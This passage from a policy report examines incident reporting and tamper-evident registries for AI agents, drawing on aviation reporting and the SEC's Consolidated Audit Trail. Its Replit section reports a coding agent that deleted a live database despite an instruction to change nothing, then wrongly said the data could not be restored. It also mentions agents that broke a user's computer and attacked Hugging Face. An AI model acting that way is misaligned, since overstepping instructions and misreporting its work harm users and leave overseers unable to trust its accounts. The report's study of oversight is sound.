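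Other states have copied the model with small changes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to METR (2026). Reports must still include the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's list. Illinois has passed a third law, which its emergency management agency will administer, according to the consultancy KPMG. A shorter deadline gives the developer less time to find out what happened before reporting, so the quality of later updates matters more.

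### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground, but only United's pilots had received a warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting confidential reports. Pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to run the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works like this:

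1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes an event and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the sender with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and keeps no record of the sender's identity.
4. It publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, without names or other identifying details.

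In return, the sender gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension. The sender must have acted inadvertently, filed the report within ten days and committed no violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA warns that nobody should use its counts to estimate how often something happens. If $N$ events occur, people notice a share $p$ of them and report a share $q$ of those they notice, the expected number of reports is

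$$R = N\,p\,q$$

Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur in one year and $pq$ is 4%, which gives 40 reports. The next year there are 800 events, but publicity raises $pq$ to 10%, which gives 80 reports. The number of reports has doubled even though the number of harmful events has fallen by a fifth. Immunity also distorts the mix of mistakes reported, because pilots have the most reason to report those that a controller has probably already seen.

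An incident rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of flights. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase could reflect worse systems, more people using the same systems, or more journalists writing about them. Complete logs would supply the denominator, the number of tasks agents carried out, but they would not reveal unreported incidents.

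### What AI companies could borrow

An independent recipient would suit AI companies well, because engineers have the same reason as pilots to distrust an agency that can punish their employer. California's SB 53 partly separates receiving reports from enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. But either office may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and the law offers no immunity in exchange for reporting.

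Immunity makes more sense for individual employees than for companies. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a serious danger or a violation of the law, but many near misses worth reporting involve neither. An engineer who left an agent's credentials exposed for an hour, with no harm done, needs the kind of protection a pilot has when reporting a mistake. A company could abuse such protection by filing a vague report about everything. Regulators could limit that by granting leniency only if the company preserved the relevant logs.

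Removing names would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots, because thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on similar routes, while a detailed account of a frontier model's behaviour may fit only one developer. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide any single one. Categories that broad would probably omit the sequence of steps that other developers need in order to learn from the case.

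They also cite the EU's aviation rules as evidence that compulsory reporting can coexist with non-punitive treatment and mandatory removal of identifying details. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears of exposing trade secrets have led to under-reporting. AI companies have similar fears, and their existing procedures vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that OpenAI described formal response plans for AI safety incidents, but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

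Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can go back to the sender or match the report with the aircraft's flight recorder. This is acceptable when the aim is to learn about common mistakes, but it would be a serious drawback for investigators trying to establish what one AI agent did.

### Linking a report to the log

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence that an operator needs to log from the information that a report discloses. Commitments can connect the two. The operator would already have entered a commitment to each record in an external registry, and the process could then run as follows:

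1. The report cites the task reference, the first and last entries for the task, the number of entries between them, and the registry's signed tree head on the day of filing.
2. Filing the report automatically starts a preservation hold on those entries.
3. The regulator receives the records and their salts. The public version contains only the citations.
4. The registry adds the report's number to the cited entries, so that anyone who finds the entries later can also find the report.
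5. If somebody discloses a record later, a reader checks it against its commitment and the tree head cited in the report.

Citing a whole range of entries prevents a company from citing only those that support its account. The check would still not detect records that were false or missing from the start.

Links would also help editors spot duplicates. Two newspapers may describe the same event so differently that an editor takes it for two, but two reports that cite the same entries clearly overlap. SB 53 and Article 73 both let a company add information after its first report. If each version went into the registry, readers could also see what the company had changed and when.

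The same method could make the ban on altering a system enforceable. If the first report included a commitment to the model version, settings and surrounding software, a regulator could later check whether the system it was examining was the one involved in the incident. Article 73 doesn't require such a commitment.

Some attacks would remain possible. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company purely to force it to disclose secrets in the resulting report, or file fabricated reports to work out a competitor's figures from published totals. The first attacker would learn very little if the public report contained only commitments. Requiring every report to cite real log entries would make reports harder to fabricate, but it would also exclude members of the public who can't access the log. They should be able to give an account name and an approximate time so that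 the registry can find the entries.

### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It ran a command anyway that erased the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation, newspapers around the world covered them, and the AI Incident Database added an entry.

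Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a review and new safeguards. Nobody seriously disputes that the deletion happened, but the details are much harder to check because several come from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it.

| Public claim | Where it came from | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had an instruction to change nothing | Lemkin's posts and screenshots | The complete input the model received before the command |
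| The agent's command deleted the data | The agent's explanation | The database's own log, with the number of records before and after each command |
| Nobody could restore the data | The agent's explanation, which Lemkin later found to be wrong | The backup system's records |
| Replit would separate test databases from live ones | Masad's public statement | A dated change log, or an outside test |

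The second row matters most. The agent said it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. If that was true, something else may have deleted the data earlier, and a rule against unauthorised commands would not have prevented the loss. If it was false, the agent may have misread a query or invented a reason afterwards. The screenshots aren't enough to tell which of these happened, but someone with access to the database's log could find out in minutes.

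A linked report would have let Lemkin cite the session and let Replit disclose the entries around the command without publishing the rest of his project. Readers could then have checked that those entries predated the dispute. But Replit supplied both the agent and the database service, so the two records that might have contradicted each other would have come through the same company. A copy of the hashes held outside Replit is therefore more valuable here than in a dispute where one of the records comes from a separate payment service.

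No law would have required a report. The loss was far below SB 53's threshold, and a general coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The public learned of the case because Lemkin chose to post about it to his large online following.

Owners who run their own agents don't need anyone's permission to examine or publish the logs. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to Buck Shlegeris's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Shlegeris was running the agent himself, so he was free to publish its log, but without a hash held by someone else, his readers would have had to trust that he hadn't edited it.

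## Deciding who runs the registry and who pays

Someone with no stake in Shlegeris's computer would have had to keep that hash safe for years. Every registry needs such a keeper, and on a larger scale, choosing one involves money and power. Most proposals use one of four arrangements, and there is a good case for each.

### Four arrangements and their supporters' case

Operators can keep their own logs and hand them over when an authority asks. This doesn't require storing conversations anywhere new, and the operator pays to store data it already has. The log rules in the EU's AI Act work this way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has relied on a similar system for decades. It sent stockbrokers paper questionnaires called "blue sheets" and has used an electronic version since the late 1980s, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit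 Trails* (2026).

Private recorders can sell the service to customers and insurers. Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Zorz that a vendor asking a customer to trust the vendor's own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". Kuan compares the service with SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls, which requires an independent auditor. A private recorder can use contracts to serve its customers in other countries, and it loses business if it leaks their records.

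Several independent public logs can store cryptographic commitments to records instead of the records themselves. No single log holder can then hide or rewrite an entry, and anyone who steals a log's data can't read the records from it. A bank in Singapore can check an entry from an operator in Texas without asking either government.

If a public body holds the records centrally, investigators can search every company's records at once, even when they don't know which company to ask. A power to demand logs is of little use until somebody has identified the operator, and Hugging Face went a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it. A legal duty to report also covers companies that would never volunteer their records.

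| | Operators' own logs | Private recorder | Public logs of commitments | Central public registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, since the suspect holds the evidence | Moderate, since the recorded party often pays | Strong, if different organisations run the logs | Strong against companies, weak if the state is a party |
| Security | One breach exposes one operator's customers | One breach exposes every client | A breach exposes metadata | One breach could expose everyone |
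| Cost | Low, and the operator pays | Moderate, and customers pay | Low, but nobody has to pay | High, and taxpayers or the industry pay |
| Reach across borders | Depends on cooperation between authorities | Wherever contracts reach | Worldwide | Mostly stops at the border |
| Abuse by the holder | Deleting or withholding records | Selling data or pleasing the client | Refusing entries or hiding search results | Surveillance |

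These arrangements have different weaknesses, so they combine well. Operators can keep the text, several logs can hold commitments to it, and a regulator can demand the text and check it against the logs. The hard choice is whether a public body should also hold the content of the records. The best evidence on this comes from American share trading.

### From the flash crash to 154 trillion events a year

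On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within the hour. Nearly $1 trillion in value temporarily vanished, and some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Regulators did not understand what had happened. The blue sheets covered only completed trades, so they left out orders that traders placed and then cancelled. Chan and colleagues cite the crash as a case of automated systems in a destabilising feedback loop, which makes it a reasonable precedent for AI agents.

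Twenty days later, the SEC proposed a single record of every order, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully running in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal.

Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, including changes and cancellations. When one firm passes an order to another, both generally report it. Software then links the steps under a single identifier, which the companies in the shirt dispute lacked. Firms report by 8 a.m. the next day and correct their errors by the third day, and regulators get the corrected, linked version on the sixth. This schedule is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow for stopping an agent that is still moving money.

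The SEC planned for the CAT to take in 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* puts the cost of building the system at $518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate.

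The overrun looks different per record. The SEC's plan implied 14.6 trillion records a year, so

$$\frac{\$55.8\text{ million}}{14.6\text{ trillion}} \approx \$3.80 \text{ per million}, \qquad \frac{\$248\text{ million}}{154\text{ trillion}} \approx \$1.60 \text{ per million}$$

where the second figure sets the 2025 budget against the 2024 volume. Each record cost less than half of what the SEC had expected, but there were ten times as many. Part of the growth came from price quotes for options, which rose from about 9 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 244 billion in March 2025. Anyone who plans a registry for agents will probably find volumes at least as hard to predict.

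The exchanges have since cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, largely by processing and storing less data. They may now delete market makers' options quotes after six months and all other records after three years.

### Who voted and who paid

The exchanges own the CAT together with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Each exchange has one vote, while brokers can only advise. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes.

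In 2023, the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass all of their costs for the Consolidated Audit Trail on to brokers. A federal appeals court cancelled it on 25 July 2025. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, the court objected that the exchanges could pass on the costs while keeping control of the budget, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the audit trail itself intact. The exchanges kept it running on reserves they had collected under the cancelled model.

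In March 2026, the SEC approved a new model that splits the cost equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers, and ends all billing of brokers after March 2028. The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that model too. SIFMA, the industry's main trade group, asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

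On 20 November, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Much of the industry had asked for this, including SIFMA in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Supporters of the change expect a regulator to weigh the cost of each feature more carefully if it has to ask Congress for the money.

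Investors would probably still pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail under the SEC's proposal, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which pass them to brokers, who pass them to customers. The proposal would mainly change who controls the spending. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that it would remove more than $100 million in annual costs, but the audit trail's budget had already fallen by $92 million from its first 2025 figure, so most of that saving has probably happened.

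Designers of agent registries can learn from this history that whoever decides what to record should have to find the money for it, and that the clocks used to timestamp records have to agree. The proposal would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to check them before trading opens. METR had to estimate when the agents acted in the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI's transcripts didn't include the times.

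### Taking the names out

The original plan put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the CAT. In 2020, the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers and full birth dates, and in 2025 it let them leave out Americans' names and addresses. In January 2026, it ended all collection of customers' details and allowed the exchanges to delete those already collected.

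Each customer is still identified by a pseudonym. The broker turns the customer's tax number into a coded value, and a separate system turns that value into an identifier that is the same at every broker. Regulators can follow one customer through the whole market, but must ask a broker for the name. This works less well for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so get several identifiers. A registry of agents with owners all over the world would have the same problem on a larger scale.

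The American Securities Association also wants the pseudonym abolished, because it ties each investor to a permanent, searchable trading history. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that its exchanges need the pseudonym to do their job as regulators. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce defending people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing".

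Insiders are a risk even when outsiders can't get in, and the CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes an SEC employee who opened files on an active investigation at home without permission and showed them to her adult son, who posted a screenshot on X. The files came from the SEC's case-management system, so the episode isn't evidence that the CAT leaks, but it shows that an agency can have trouble controlling its own staff's access to sensitive records.

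A central registry of agents' actions could record pseudonyms and leave the names with operators. The rest of the record would be much harder to make anonymous, because an instruction to an agent may include private details, such as those of someone's divorce, whereas a share order contains only a price, a quantity and a few codes.

### How certificate logs manage without a budget

Certificate Transparency has no common budget. Google, Cloudflare and certificate authorities such as DigiCert run logs at their own expense, and Let's Encrypt relies on sponsors and donations. Browser makers pay because they want their users to be safe. Certificate authorities can't sell certificates that browsers will reject for lack of logging, so they have a reason both to take part and to help pay for the logs.

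The SEC needed a legal duty to make brokers report and a fee to fund the system, and both ended up in court. Certificate logs avoided most of these problems because a few rich companies had the power to impose the rule and were willing to pay for much of the infrastructure. But companies that pay voluntarily can also stop paying, which is another reason to send every entry to more than one log.

There is no obvious volunteer to run logs of agents' actions. Large AI companies could afford to run them, but they would be recording their own agents' actions. DigiCert is in a similar position because it both issues certificates and runs certificate logs, but outside monitors make that tolerable. Card networks might pay for logs of agents' purchases, because they already handle payment disputes.

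### What a billion actions a day would cost

Suppose agents carry out a billion recorded actions a day. If each action produces one of Figuera's receipts, at 467 bytes, a year of receipts takes up

$$10^9 \times 467 \times 365 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 170 terabytes. If the registry also keeps the content, at an assumed 20 kilobytes per action, it needs about 7.3 petabytes, 43 times as much.

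Neither amount is expensive to store. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing one year's receipts for a year costs about $41,000, and storing the content costs about $1.75 million. Three copies would triple both figures. Ten security staff at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million, more than a single copy of the content, and a store of everyone's instructions to their agents would need many more than ten.

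Reading the records costs far more than storing them. Twenty kilobytes of text is about 5,000 tokens, so a billion actions a day come to 5 trillion tokens. If an AI reader costs $1 per million tokens, reading everything once costs $5 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year. Reading one action in a thousand costs about as much as storing all of them. The registry would also need people to check the AI readers' work, since AI readers made many mistakes in METR's investigation.

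The CAT's accounts also suggest that a registry budget covering only disk space would leave out most of the cost. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts cloud hosting at $21.4 million for the first quarter and $18.7 million for each of the next two quarters. At that rate, hosting would take up about half of the $156 million that the exchanges first approved for the year.

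### What could make companies take part

Legislation is the surest way to get everyone to report, but it is slow, and laws so far, such as the EU's AI Act, mostly rely on logs that operators keep themselves. Unlike any AI regulator, the SEC also knew who had to report, because brokers must register before they can trade.

Procurement could work faster. A hospital or ministry could refuse to buy an agent unless someone outside the vendor holds the hashes of the agent's log. Kuan says vendors adopt halo-record "because it closes deals", but also that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. SOC 2 reports are some evidence that this approach can work, since no general law requires them and many software companies get one because their customers insist.

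Insurers could charge less for agents with good records, or refuse to cover agents without them. They would have reason to read the records carefully, since they pay when an agent causes a loss. But an insurer may also use the record to reject a claim, and an operator that expects this will want to record as little as the policy allows.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines certification with insurance. Kuan says the standard now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs, and that insurers are starting to ask about it too. Kuan hopes to sell a witness service, and so would benefit if this demand grew. The requirement may also be too weak, because an operator could claim that a hash chain it alone holds is tamper-evident. A standard that specified an outside witness would make the evidence much more independent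 of the operator.

A receiver's incentive depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a retailer takes a million orders a year from agents, customers dispute 0.5% of them, and the average disputed order is worth £40. If signed receipts let the retailer win an extra fifth of these disputes, it keeps another £40,000 a year, so it could afford to pay up to 4p per order. The retailer gains nothing from recording an agent that only reads its returns policy, so it seems likely to keep such records only if the law requires them.

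### Agents that stay outside

Small developers can afford the recording itself, since the halo-record code is free and takes one line of Python to add to an agent. They would have more trouble with the work that comes with keeping records, such as guarding keys, answering legal requests and handling deletions. A rule designed for a company the size of OpenAI could push them towards the few large platforms that offer these services, which would concentrate both the records and the market.

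A threshold for registration would help, and the SEC's rule for large traders is a useful model. A trader who buys and sells more than 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day must register and give the identification number it receives to every broker it uses. Brokers must also watch for large traders who haven't registered. An AI regulator could similarly require owners to register if their agents spend above some limit, and ask banks to watch for owners who haven't.

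Openly released models are harder to cover. Their developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so requiring developers to record that use would in effect ban open release. Chan and colleagues note that a user could also build an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looks significant enough on its own to justify recording. In 2024, they expected operators to account for a substantial share of agents' activity, because only operators offered the most capable models. That is less reassuring now that Hugging Face has used a downloaded model on its own machines to analyse a complex intrusion within hours.

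Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help with the largest private deployments, which use enough hardware to be noticeable. A cloud company might recognise that a customer is running thousands of agents, but it would not see a single agent running on a home computer. The company may also identify the wrong person. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a sandbox that an unrelated customer had rented from Modal.

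The agents outside a registry are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the registry covers 90% of agents' actions, and an unregistered action is five times as likely to be harmful. The share of harmful actions that the registry misses is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5} \approx 36\%$$

Receipts from banks and other receivers can fill some of the gaps in the registry, whoever runs the agent. The registry can still be useful despite the remaining gaps, as long as nobody treats an empty search result as proof that no agent was involved.

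### A test for a proposed registry

Anyone who proposes a registry should be able to answer five questions before collecting the first record. For the shop with the overpaid refund, the answers might be:

1. **What question will it answer?** Whether the agent refunded more than the customer's complaint justified.
2. **Which threat does it resist?** The software company rewriting or withholding the conversation after a dispute starts. It doesn't resist a software company that commits to a false conversation from the outset.
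3. **Who will read it?** A named person at the shop, who checks every refund that exceeds the price of the broken item, with time set aside to do it each day.
4. **When does it delete?** The text and its salt go after one year, unless somebody has reported a problem. The log drops its entries in monthly segments.
5. **What result would justify closing it?** If the registry costs £20,000 a year and the average disputed refund is £40, it has to correct the outcome of 500 disputes a year to pay for itself. The shop closes it if it falls well short for two years and has exposed no serious fault in the agent.

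The last answer is the easiest to leave out, and it is the hardest to add once companies have built their systems around the registry and people's jobs depend on it. In April 2026, nearly fourteen years after adopting the rule that created the CAT, the SEC asked the public which tasks regulators needed it for and whether they needed it at all.
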